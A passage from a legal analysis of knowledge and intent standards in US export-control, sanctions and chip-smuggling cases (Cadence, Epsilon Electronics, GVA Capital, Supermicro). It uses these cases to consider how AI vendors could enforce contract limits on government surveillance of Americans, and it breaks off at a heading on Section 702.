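| 57 | Transfer of software and technology to Phytium | Reason to know that the earlier exports were illegal |
| 58 | Attempted transfer of hardware to Phytium | The same |
| 59–61 | Software downloads by three listed companies | None |

The last three charges concern customers Cadence had already cut off, including Huawei. Gaps in Cadence's systems still let them download software, mostly without the keys needed to use it. Cadence had tried to comply, but that is not a defense under strict liability.

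BIS imposed a $95.3 million civil penalty and ordered two audits of Cadence's export compliance. In the criminal case, which required proof that the company acted willfully, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, pay a $72.5 million fine and forfeit $45.3 million. BIS and the Justice Department credited part of each other's penalties, which reduced the total from $213.1 million to about $140.6 million.

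BIS sent Cadence an administrative subpoena in February 2021, and a grand jury subpoena followed in November 2023. Cadence handed over emails, investigated itself and arranged interviews, but prosecutors reduced its credit for cooperation because it had failed to obtain some employees' messages and to help arrange interviews with some staff in China. An AI vendor that suspected an agency of breaking a usage restriction would start with roughly what Cadence's compliance staff had in 2020, its own account records. Those records were enough for Cadence to drop a customer, but the email about the "too sensitive" name came from among the people hiding the truth, and in an AI contract the agency would hold the equivalent email.

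### Giving notice in advance

BIS can also warn companies of risks before they act. Its regulations include "Know Your Customer" guidance with a list of red flags, which dates from the mid-1980s, and it expects an exporter who encounters a red flag to make inquiries before shipping. Carlson and Huneke list six more notices that BIS issued with other agencies in 2023 alone, and argue that exporters could hardly claim to be unaware of the risks these describe. They think an exporter can still make a sale after encountering a red flag, but only after doing enough research to establish that no evasion will happen. A customer's own word is not enough. Hughes Hubbard notes that neither the letter of assurance Cadence had obtained from CSCC nor its certificates from Phytium protected it.

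BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that dealings with a particular customer or product require a license. BIS sent Cadence such a letter about CSCC on November 2, 2021, more than a year after Cadence ended the relationship. A letter in 2015 would have made it much harder for the sales staff to keep selling under the other name.

Since 2022 BIS has used public notices in a similar way for whole industries. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes a list BIS published of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of the rules. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to service, finance or otherwise deal in an item with knowledge that a violation has occurred in connection with it. According to Lichtenbaum, any company that serviced one of those aircraft after BIS published the list had the required knowledge.

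On May 13, 2025, BIS applied the same method to AI chips. It announced "a high probability" that China's advanced AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, had needed a US license during design and production. A company that uses one of these chips without checking for a license therefore risks violating General Prohibition Ten.

BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on American chips the same day. Exporters may need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they have knowledge that the center will use them to train AI models for parties headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement also covers Americans who support such training, and it warns exporters not to "self-blind". Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for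 Companies* treats training for a Chinese customer as a red flag, after which the exporter must judge whether it has knowledge of the military use. The firm warns that ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

BIS added eleven red flags for chip sales (Hughes Hubbard, 2025). They include an unknown installation address, a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China.

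An AI vendor cannot do this to an agency on its own authority. It could write to the agency that a certain data set consists mostly of Americans' records. If the contract bans knowing surveillance, the letter would be good evidence of what the agency knew. The letter would help much less under OpenAI's March clause, which depends on what the analyst intended.

### What the standard let BIS prove

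BIS could have charged the 56 exports to CSCC as strict-liability violations, as it did with the three sets of downloads. Crowell's *Joint Criminal and Civil Export Controls Enforcement* notes that BIS more commonly uses the provision that has no knowledge element. By alleging knowledge, BIS made the case more serious and gave other exporters a detailed list of the facts it will use against them.

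The standard mattered more for the transfers to Phytium. Phytium was not on the Entity List at the time, so BIS's charges depended on Cadence knowing that the goods had reached CSCC illegally. Cadence had found signs in late 2020 that CSCC was associated with the university, but BIS did not list CSCC as an alias until June 2022. If the rule had required actual knowledge, Cadence could reasonably have argued that it only suspected a connection and had cut off the customer as a precaution. That argument is much weaker under the high-probability standard, because Cadence's files contained the university email addresses and records of the installations on campus.

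The Justice Department evidently thought it could prove more than awareness of a high probability, since Cadence admitted in the plea to knowing that CSCC was an alias. That seems right for the sales staff. The standard matters most for employees like the credit manager, who found it odd that a customer buying millions of dollars of equipment had left no trace online but may never have heard of the university.

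It is less clear whether the definition covers the credit manager. BIS said the finance staff knew information that "should have prompted further due diligence", and wrote in its summary that the link "should have been apparent" to employees in several roles. This wording is close to the reasonable-person test that BIS proposed in 2004 and withdrew. Because Cadence settled, no judge had to decide whether the definition extends that far.

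### The exporters' objections

Exporters object that investigators judge them with hindsight, reading years of emails together and already knowing who the customer was, while the employees saw one order at a time. Carlson and Huneke expect US authorities to judge past conduct by today's national security concerns, "fairly or not". GW Thompson Law discusses a case in which the alleged knowledge rested on a tip from outside the company, and asks whether a message that the recipient may never have read can show that an exporter knew anything. The objection is weak for Cadence's sales staff, who were hiding the customer's name within three months of its listing. It is stronger for the finance staff, although the credit manager remarked at the time that the customer was strange.

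Companies also complain about the burden of checking. Some commenters on the 2004 proposal argued that BIS was adding red flags without explaining when each one applied. BIS had offered exporters a safe harbor from liability if they reported each red flag and how they had resolved it. It expected to answer most reports within 45 days. Several commenters predicted that few firms would use the safe harbor, and some thought applying for a license would be simpler.

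A broad standard can also lead companies to refuse lawful business. BIS largely accepted this in 2004, when it wrote that a company with reason to believe a sale needs a license can be expected to apply for one or forgo the sale. Under the 2025 guidance, a cloud provider in Malaysia that cannot confirm where every user is headquartered may have trouble buying chips even if none of its users is Chinese.

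BIS can accept that result because exporters and their customers bear most of the burden, which in an AI contract would fall on the government. An agency held to a reason-to-know standard would need to check nationality before many searches and abandon some lawful ones when the check was inconclusive. BIS can impose such a standard by regulation, but an AI vendor needs the agency to agree to it.

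## Epsilon Electronics and a sanctions system where intent sets the penalty

Three of the 61 charges against Cadence alleged no state of mind, because BIS did not have to prove one. Most civil cases under American economic sanctions work the same way. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, can penalize a company for dealing with a sanctioned person without showing that the company knew or suspected it was doing so. The company's knowledge matters later, when OFAC sets the size of the penalty.

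### Liability without a state of mind

Most sanctions programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and people after declaring a national emergency. OFAC keeps a list of "specially designated nationals", people and organizations that Americans may not do business with, and it enforces wider bans on trade with countries such as Iran. The act allows a civil penalty for any violation but makes only willful violations a crime.

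A bank that processes a payment for a listed person violates the rules even if the sender misspelled the name and the bank's screening software missed it. One argument for such a severe rule is that the bank can check its customers far more easily than OFAC can prove what the bank knew.

OFAC does not penalize every violation it finds. In 2011 it learned that Epsilon Electronics, a California wholesaler of car stereos, had sent a package to an address in Tehran in 2008. Epsilon's president denied knowing about it and suggested that a lower-level employee was responsible. OFAC did not have to determine whether this was true. It closed the matter in January 2012 with a cautionary letter, imposing no penalty but warning that it could consider the shipment in a future case.

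An AI vendor whose contract bans all surveillance of Americans could write a similar letter to an agency. It could point to a search that tracked an American and ask the agency to fix the problem, without accusing anyone of lying. If the contract bans only intentional surveillance, the vendor can't claim a breach without accusing an official of intending the surveillance.

### One $200,000 transaction, four penalties

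Suppose an American consulting firm does $200,000 of work for a listed Russian businessman. OFAC's enforcement guidelines start from a base penalty, which depends on the value of the transaction, whether the firm reported itself before OFAC found out, and whether the case is "egregious". According to an article on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' publications, OFAC decides whether a case is egregious based mainly on whether the violator acted willfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of the conduct. OFAC gives less weight to harm to the sanctions program and the violator's own characteristics.

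The legal maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the fixed sum at $377,700. That figure still applies because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for the usual yearly increase, according to Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). The firm's maximum is therefore $400,000, twice the value of the consulting work.

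| | Firm reported itself | Firm did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | $100,000 (half the transaction's value) | $377,700 (the scheduled amount) |
| **Egregious** | $200,000 (half the maximum) | $400,000 (the maximum) |

A table in the guidelines sets the scheduled amount, which rises with the size of the transaction. Under OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022), the scheduled amount equals the fixed sum for every transaction of $200,000 or more. OFAC then raises or lowers the base penalty for other circumstances, such as a clean record.

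For a transaction of this size, reporting matters more than intent. A firm that broke the rule on purpose and reported itself faces a base penalty of $200,000, while a firm that broke it by accident and was caught by OFAC faces $377,700. For much larger transactions, intent matters more than reporting. If the work had been worth $10 million and the firm had not reported itself, the base penalty would be $377,700 in an ordinary case and $20 million in an egregious one, about 53 times as much.

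An AI vendor could not copy this table into a contract with an agency, because American courts generally refuse to enforce payments set as punishment rather than as a reasonable estimate of the loss. But other consequences could depend on intent. A contract might require an agency to delete the results of a mistaken search, and let the vendor cut off access after a deliberate one. The vendor would then have to prove intent only to cut off access.

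### The Iran rule on goods sent through another country

The Iran regulations depart from strict liability in one common situation, when the buyer is outside Iran. The ban on exports to Iran covers such a sale if the seller has "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods are "intended specifically" for Iran. Selling car stereos to a distributor in Dubai is ordinarily legal, but it is illegal if the distributor plans to send them on to Iran and the exporter has reason to know it. Without the mental-state requirement, an American wholesaler would be liable for the plans of customers it had no way to investigate.

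Surveillance of Americans through an AI model raises a similar problem. A search for a phone number looks the same whether the number belongs to a Canadian or an American, and the analyst may or may not have had reason to know which. So the Iran rule is a closer model for an AI contract than most sanctions rules.

The leading case is *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. TREA, et al*, decided in 2017 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. While investigating the package to Tehran, OFAC noticed wire transfers to Epsilon from a Dubai bank on behalf of Asra International, a distributor there. Epsilon had sent Asra 34 shipments between 2008 and 2011, and it sent five more between February and May 2012, after the cautionary letter. The 39 shipments were worth about $3.4 million. Epsilon told OFAC that it had no dealings with Iran and that none of the goods were meant to go there.

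In July 2014 OFAC imposed a penalty of $4,073,000. It treated the 34 earlier shipments as non-egregious, for a base penalty of $2,823,000, somewhat less than the goods were worth. It treated the last five as egregious because Epsilon had received the letter. Those five shipments were worth $35,629 in total, but they added $1,250,000 to the penalty because OFAC applied the maximum at the time, $250,000 per violation.

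### Whether the stereos had to reach Iran

Epsilon first argued that OFAC had not shown that any Epsilon goods entered Iran. Judge Thomas Griffith, writing for the majority, held that OFAC did not have to. He compared exporting to mailing a birthday card, which a person will say she sent even if it hasn't arrived. An exporter has likewise exported goods "to Iran" once it has put them in transit with Iran as the intended destination. Epsilon's violation was therefore complete when it shipped the goods with reason to know of Asra's plans.

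Epsilon also claimed that exporters had long relied on an "inventory exception" that protected them when the foreign buyer put the goods into its general stock. The court found no such exception in the regulation or in OFAC's 2002 guidance. If Epsilon had reason to know that Asra specifically meant to send the goods to Iran, it did not matter whether they first went into Asra's general stock in Dubai.

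Judge Laurence Silberman dissented in part. OFAC's final notice had stated that the facts "tend to show" the goods "were sent to Iran", and he thought the agency was avoiding the question of whether their arrival there mattered. He would have made OFAC reconsider all 39 shipments. He asked whether the majority would hold an exporter in Omaha liable for shipping goods to his brother-in-law in Chicago, who was supposed to send them on to Iran but took legal advice and kept them.

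Under the majority's reading, OFAC did not have to show that the car stereos ended up in Iran. An AI vendor would have similar trouble tracing how its product is used, because it may see the request an official sends to its model but will rarely see what the agency does with the answer. The vendor has less to prove if its contract forbids asking the model to track an American than if it forbids surveillance, because a lawyer could argue that surveillance happens only later, when the agency uses the answer.

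### The evidence for the first 34 shipments

Most of the evidence against Epsilon was on the public internet. Asra's English-language website gave an address in Dubai and another in Tehran. It advertised ten years in Iran's car audio market and 150 sales agents in Iranian cities, and every dealer it listed was in Iran. The D.C. Circuit held that OFAC could reasonably infer that the Dubai company sold only to Iran.

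The court wrote that Epsilon "had reason to know these facts" because they were available on a public website. This standard is more demanding for exporters than the one BIS used against Cadence, because an exporter that had never looked at its customer's website could still be liable under the sanctions rule.

Epsilon had looked at Asra's website, though. Its own site had a photo gallery labeled "Iran", with pictures copied from Asra's site, which visitors reached by clicking on an Iranian flag. The Internet Archive, which saves old versions of web pages, had recorded the gallery nineteen times between 2007 and 2012. Epsilon blamed the flag on an outside web developer whom it had told to make the company look global, but it did not explain the photographs. There was also a 2008 freight document for a shipment from Epsilon's address to the Tehran company.

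Epsilon's best answer was a letter from a manager at the Dubai company claiming that the Tehran company was a separate business that had pirated its trademarks. The letter was dated three weeks before Epsilon responded to OFAC's proposed penalty, but Epsilon left it out of that response, and the court would not consider it.

None of this evidence concerned a particular shipment. OFAC proved what kind of customer Asra was, and the court applied that conclusion to all 34 shipments. The judges did not decide whether knowing that Asra dealt *predominantly* with Iran would have been enough, since the evidence suggested that it dealt with no other country before 2012. A vendor could try the same approach under a "reason to know" clause. If an office used a model only on a database of Americans' phone records, that fact would be evidence about every search the office ran, and the vendor could make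 its case without reading each one. *Epsilon* does not settle whether this would work for a database in which Americans are only the majority.

The vendor would face a harder test in court than OFAC did, however. Courts defer to an agency's findings of fact, so the D.C. Circuit asked only whether OFAC had "substantial evidence", which can be less than a preponderance, that Epsilon had reason to know about Iran. A vendor suing an agency for breach of contract would get no such deference and would have to persuade the judge that its account was more likely than not true.

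### The last five shipments

Alongside the five shipments in 2012, Epsilon's sales staff received emails from Shahriar Hashemi, a manager at Asra, about plans for a shop in Dubai. He complained about another Dubai retailer that sold Epsilon's products, worried that the equipment might not withstand the heat, and said he expected customers from Central Asia, Africa and Jordan. One of Epsilon's owners told him the Dubai market was "all yours". If Epsilon believed Hashemi, it had reason to think these goods were staying in Dubai.

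OFAC's lawyer told the judges that the agency had not found the emails credible. But neither OFAC's proposed penalty nor its final notice mentioned them, and the internal memorandum that did gave only partial reasons for doubting them. In it, OFAC noted that Epsilon and Hashemi had written all of them after its first subpoena. The D.C. Circuit saw two possible explanations for the timing. The two companies might have invented the Dubai shop to cover up sales to Iran, or Epsilon might have taken the warning seriously and kept selling to Asra only because it honestly believed the new orders were for Dubai. OFAC had never explained why it preferred the first explanation.

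The memorandum also noted that the shop did not open until April 2012, after three of the five shipments had left. The court replied that the question was what Epsilon had reason to know when it shipped the goods, and that the late opening did not show Epsilon doubted the plan. The judges also found the small value of the shipments puzzling, since Epsilon knew OFAC was investigating and would have been risking $250,000 to sell about $100 worth of equipment.

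The court called the question close. All three judges agreed that OFAC had not justified its conclusion about the five violations. But the court did not clear Epsilon of them, and OFAC could find liability again if it explained its decision properly.

The warning letter therefore let OFAC treat the later shipments as egregious, but it also gave Epsilon a reason to put an innocent purpose in writing. Officials who know that a vendor is watching have the same incentive. A tasking order that describes a search as a hunt for foreign couriers might be honest, or the official might have written it with a future dispute in mind. A vendor that had only the order and the search log would be no better able than OFAC was to tell which.

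### How Epsilon's case ended

OFAC had treated all 39 shipments more harshly because of the five later ones, so the court told it to recalculate the whole penalty. OFAC canceled its 2014 notice, according to a note it added to its *Enforcement Information for July 25, 2014* (2014), and Epsilon settled for $1.5 million, a little over a third of the original penalty.

OFAC's *Enforcement Information for September 13, 2018* (2018) lists the factors behind the new figure. The aggravating factors were a systematic pattern of conduct, the value of the goods and the lack of any compliance program. The mitigating factors were Epsilon's clean record over the previous five years, its small size and some cooperation. The list does not include the warning letter, which had accounted for the egregious finding in 2014. By 2018, Epsilon had stopped selling to Asra and set up a compliance program.

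The settlement came seven years after OFAC discovered the Tehran package. OFAC had subpoenaed Epsilon and its bank, the careless defendant had a page of photographs from Iran on its own website, and the legal standard did not require actual knowledge. OFAC still had to settle for less once credible-looking evidence of an innocent belief emerged.

### When "knowingly" includes "should have known"

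The third-country rule names both "knowledge" and "reason to know". Other sanctions rules use only "knowingly" and define it to cover both. The Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations, under which the Treasury can restrict a foreign bank's access to the American financial system for knowingly handling certain Iranian business, define "knowingly" to mean that a person has actual knowledge or "should have known". The terrorism sanctions use the same definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 594.321* (2019), and apply it to conduct, circumstances and results.

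Under these sanctions rules, a banker who should have noticed something but did not has acted knowingly, although in ordinary English the banker did not know it. By contrast, the export-control definition that BIS applied to Cadence requires awareness of a high probability even for "reason to know." The two agencies enforce overlapping restrictions, often against the same companies, but use the same words to mean different things.

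Judges ordinarily apply the definitions that drafters supply, even odd ones, in contracts as well as regulations. So the parties to an AI contract can keep the word "intentionally" and still decide what it covers. They could provide that a user acts intentionally if the user knew, or should have known, that the target was an American. Defining "intentionally" as "for the purpose of" would instead put the consulate search outside the ban. An agency that wanted the qualifier to protect it would resist a broad definition, and might prefer to leave the word undefined and argue about it later.

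### Exxon and the limit of fair notice

Under strict liability, OFAC doesn't have to prove what a company knew about the facts, but it must still give companies a fair chance to know what the rules forbid. In 2014 Exxon Mobil signed eight agreements with Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, and Rosneft's president, Igor Sechin, signed for Rosneft. OFAC had put Sechin on its sanctions list but not Rosneft, according to Crowell & Moring's *District Court Overturns OFAC's $2 Million Fine Against Exxon Mobil* (2020). In July 2017 OFAC fined Exxon $2 million on the theory that Sechin's signatures were a prohibited service to the company.

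Exxon sued, which Arnold & Porter (2020) describes as rare. Exxon knew who was signing. The dispute was over whether the regulations made clear that a listed man's signature on behalf of an unlisted company counted as a service from him. In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), Judge Jane Boyle of the federal district court in Dallas ruled that OFAC had violated the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment by failing to give fair notice, and threw out the penalty.

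Silberman had hinted at a similar defense in *Epsilon*. He wrote that he would have been inclined to reject liability altogether if Epsilon had argued that an agency should not impose a penalty under an ambiguous regulation it was interpreting for the first time.

An agency accused of breaking its contract with a vendor cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment, which protects companies from the government, but it can make much the same argument about the contract's wording. If the contract doesn't define "domestic surveillance", government lawyers will argue that nobody could have expected the term to cover a query of commercially available location data. Removing the word "intentionally" from a ban would not answer that argument, because it concerns what the ban covers and not what the official intended.

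### GVA Capital and actual knowledge

On June 12, 2025, OFAC imposed the maximum penalty, $215,988,868, on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm. It was OFAC's largest fine since its 2023 settlement with the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Imposes $216 Million Penalty on Silicon Valley Venture Capital Firm* (2025). GVA did not settle or admit wrongdoing, so the account of its conduct comes from OFAC.

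According to OFAC (2025), in 2016 GVA's senior managers flew to the French estate of Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire and politician, and persuaded him to invest $20 million in an American company. He invested through a Guernsey partnership, and GVA dealt with his nephew from then on. OFAC added Kerimov to its sanctions list in April 2018. GVA asked for legal advice, and its lawyers wrongly concluded that the partnership was not itself subject to the sanctions. But they warned that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly.

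GVA then transferred the investment once, tried twice to sell it, and prepared to distribute the shares after the company went public. During the attempted sales, it consulted the nephew, who it knew represented Kerimov. The mistake in the legal opinion might have supported a claim of honest error, but GVA had ignored the opinion's warning. In a 2023 lawsuit about the investment, GVA also told a federal court that Kerimov had "installed" the nephew to manage it.

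OFAC could establish the violations without showing what GVA knew, because they consisted of dealing, or trying to deal, in a listed man's property. It used GVA's knowledge to classify the case as egregious and to justify the maximum penalty. For the four dealings, which involved $18.5 million, $20 million, $50 million and $18.5 million, OFAC charged $214 million, twice their total. If OFAC had treated them as non-egregious, the base penalty at the current rate would have been about $1.5 million.

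The other $1,988,868 was for producing documents late. GVA answered OFAC's 2021 subpoena with about 173 records and certified that its response was complete. After OFAC proposed a penalty two years later, GVA produced roughly 1,300 more. OFAC counted each of the 28 months of delay as a separate violation, which works out to $71,031 a month. OFAC can penalize a failure to hand over information whether or not it alleges any other wrongdoing.

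An agency that withheld its search logs for 28 months would be liable to an AI vendor only if their contract required it to produce them. If the contract set a deadline, the vendor could prove a breach by showing that the agency missed it, without knowing what any official intended.

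## Chip-smuggling prosecutions and the proof of willfulness

OFAC did not have to prove what GVA Capital knew, but in criminal cases federal prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew he was breaking the law. Like the 1977 sanctions law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which underlies BIS's export rules, makes only willful violations a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Since late 2025, prosecutors have used the 2018 act against people accused of smuggling servers and Nvidia AI chips into China, and their evidence shows how much it takes to prove willfulness.

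### What "willfully" means

The leading case on willfulness concerns Sillasse Bryan, who dealt in guns in Brooklyn without a federal license. He had other people buy pistols for him in Ohio, and they made false statements to get them. He promised these buyers that he would file off the serial numbers, and he resold the guns on street corners known for drug dealing. The statute punished anyone who "willfully" dealt in firearms without a license, and Bryan argued that prosecutors had not shown he knew about the licensing rule.

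In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold Sillasse Bryan's conviction for dealing in firearms without a federal license. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that prosecutors had to prove Bryan knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which law it broke. Bryan had used straw buyers who made false statements when buying the guns, and he had promised them he would file off the serial numbers. The jury could infer from this that he knew he was breaking the law, since someone who thinks his business is lawful has little reason to do these things.

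Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that once the Court looked beyond the offense charged, it had no principled way to decide which law the defendant must know he is breaking. The majority kept a stricter test for some tax and bank-reporting crimes because their technical rules could trap people who believe they are doing nothing wrong. Trade rules are technical too, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the *Bryan* test to the Iran sanctions in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010).

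An exporter who deliberately sends servers to Shanghai in the honest belief that they need no license has acted purposely but not willfully. BIS could fine him, but prosecutors could not convict him under the 2018 act.

If an AI contract banned only "willful" surveillance of Americans, an official could rely on his own agency's legal advice. An analyst whose lawyers have approved a search of purchased location data will usually believe the search is lawful. The vendor could argue for a weaker reading, since "willful" can mean less in civil cases. In *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007), a dispute about credit reports, the Supreme Court held that a "willful" violation could include a reckless one. OpenAI's March clause avoids this problem by using "intentionally", which does not ordinarily require the user to know that he is breaking a rule.

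### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* made public an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme.

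Prosecutors also charged two other men. One was Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. According to the complaint, his associates obtained chips through straw purchasers, who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports don't require a license. At several American warehouses, people working for Gong allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts.

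Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to instruct them not to say that the goods were going to China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly directed discussions about what story his company could tell to get it back. If prosecutors can prove those conversations took place, they will have evidence that Yuan knew the shipments were illegal, which shipping records alone could not show.

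Prosecutors accused Yuan of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so they must prove willfulness. They accused Gong of conspiring to smuggle goods. The smuggling statute covers anyone who "fraudulently or knowingly" exports goods contrary to law, and the word "willfully" does not appear in it. Gong faces up to 10 years in prison and Yuan up to 20.

As of December 2025, Gong and Yuan were in custody and had not stood trial. Hsu was free on bond, awaiting sentencing on February 18, 2026.

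### The Supermicro servers

A larger case concerns the California server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro (2026) responded that it was not a defendant, had put Liaw and Chang on leave, and had ended its relationship with Sun.

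According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records naming the company as the end user so that the manufacturer would approve the orders.

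In August 2025 the manufacturer audited a warehouse where the buyer claimed to be storing the servers. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had set out thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas again, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers while surveillance cameras recorded them.

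Prosecutors also describe encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to ship them, and how to hide the scheme from the manufacturer's compliance team and the American authorities. Messages about Chinese delivery addresses would show that the senders knew where the servers were going, while messages about deceiving the authorities would suggest that they knew the shipments were illegal.

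Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story. The indictment had also accused him of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

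On December 8, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that adds a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. They allege that Shao financed server purchases for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and used companies he controlled as a front (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives (Department of Justice, 2026, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*). Sun's plea settles only his own guilt, and the charges against the other three remain allegations.

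### How the government gets its evidence

The Justice Department describes the evidence in detail in its announcements but rarely explains how agents obtained it. The third column of the table shows how agents usually obtain each kind of evidence, and the last shows what a private party to a contract could expect to get without going to court.

| Evidence of intent | Case | Usual government route | What a contract party could get |
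|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted messages about destinations and concealment | Supermicro | Search warrants for phones and accounts, or a participant who hands the messages over | Nothing, unless an insider volunteers them |
| Talk of a cover story | Gatekeeper | The same, or testimony from someone who was there | The same |
| False end-user records | Supermicro | Subpoenas, or the seller's cooperation | Its own copies, but not proof that they are false |
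| Straw buyers and front companies | Both | Subpoenas for company and bank records, and interviews | The buyer's own account of who the user is |
| Wire transfers from China | Gatekeeper | Subpoenas to banks | Records of payments to itself |
| False labels and export papers | Gatekeeper | Searches, seizures and customs filings | A look at the goods, if the contract allows inspection |
| Dummy servers and camera footage | Supermicro | Official inspections, and requests or legal demands to whoever holds the footage | An inspection, but probably not the footage |
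| Guilty pleas | Both | Plea bargains backed by the threat of prison | Nothing comparable |

Of these, the inspection looks the most useful to a vendor, because the parties can write it into the contract. But the replicas show that an inspection proves little when the other side controls what the inspector sees. The vendor's own sales staff can also undermine the checks. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, one of them from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, over 74 servers that reached China, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors wrote that company staff must do an on-site check of anyone buying more than eight high-end servers, and they described an Nvidia manager as the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips.

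An agency using an AI model would have even more control over an inspection than the server buyer had. A vendor's auditor would see the records the agency chose to produce, in a building the agency ran, and might need a security clearance to get in. Lying would also have milder consequences, because a false statement to a Commerce Department officer is a federal crime, while misleading a vendor's auditor would usually expose the agency to a contract claim at most.

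Plea bargains are even harder to replace. Sun could have gone to prison for many years, which gave him a strong reason to make a deal. Breaching acceptable-use terms is not in itself a crime, and a vendor can't offer an analyst leniency in exchange for the truth about his colleagues.

The vendor might hear from a whistleblower instead. The February amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, and one of them could overhear an official explain the real purpose of a search. But if the conversation was classified, the engineer might commit a crime by repeating it to the company's lawyers.

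### The same facts under "reason to know"

Without the messages, camera footage and guilty plea, investigators in the Supermicro case would still have the purchase orders, the false end-user records and a warehouse full of replicas. But Liaw's lawyers could then argue that the buyer had deceived him along with everyone else at the manufacturer. A jury that found this plausible would have to acquit him.

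A civil case would be easier for BIS to prove. It would need to show only that Liaw was, more likely than not, aware of a high probability that the servers were going to China, and not that he thought he was breaking the law. It could point to the size of the orders, since prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. It could also ask whether anyone had confirmed that the buyer had a data center able to run them, a point covered by the red flags in the May 2025 chip guidance.

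Constantin reports that Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, and prosecutors have charged no company in the case. But if the allegations against Liaw and Chang are true, BIS could argue that Supermicro knew what they knew. BIS treated what Cadence's sales staff knew as Cadence's knowledge, even though the staff had hidden it from the compliance team.

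The auditors who inspected the replicas would have a good defense under either standard, because they checked for the right thing and someone went to great trouble to deceive them. Under the *Epsilon* version of "reason to know", the inspection itself would also help their defense, whereas a company that had never visited the warehouse could not claim that the replicas had fooled it.

In the Gatekeeper case, the relabeling would count as evidence under any of these standards. A worker who replaces Nvidia's label with that of a company he has never heard of has good reason to suspect that someone is disguising the goods. Whether he also knew that they were going to China, or that sending them there was illegal, would depend on what Gong's people told him.

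Prosecutors in both cases rely heavily on evidence of concealment, as they did against Bryan. Concealment suggests willfulness in these cases because an ordinary business seldom has an innocent reason to change serial numbers or invent a supplier. But an intelligence agency may lawfully use a cover name, hide the target of a search from its suppliers, and buy through another company as part of its routine security rules. A vendor that discovered these precautions would learn very little about whether the official knew that a search was forbidden.

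## Section 702 and the ban on intentionally targeting Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, limits the government itself, whereas in the export and sanctions cases government investigators had to find out what private companies knew. It lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a court order for each person. It also forbids them to "intentionally" target anyone they know to be in the United States, and OpenAI's March clause uses the word "intentionally" too.

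The agencies are policed by other parts of the government, not by the companies that hand over the messages. The statute lets officials direct a provider to supply whatever help the collection needs. The provider can challenge that directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a special court that oversees the program, but it has no say in how analysts use the messages.

### What the statute forbids

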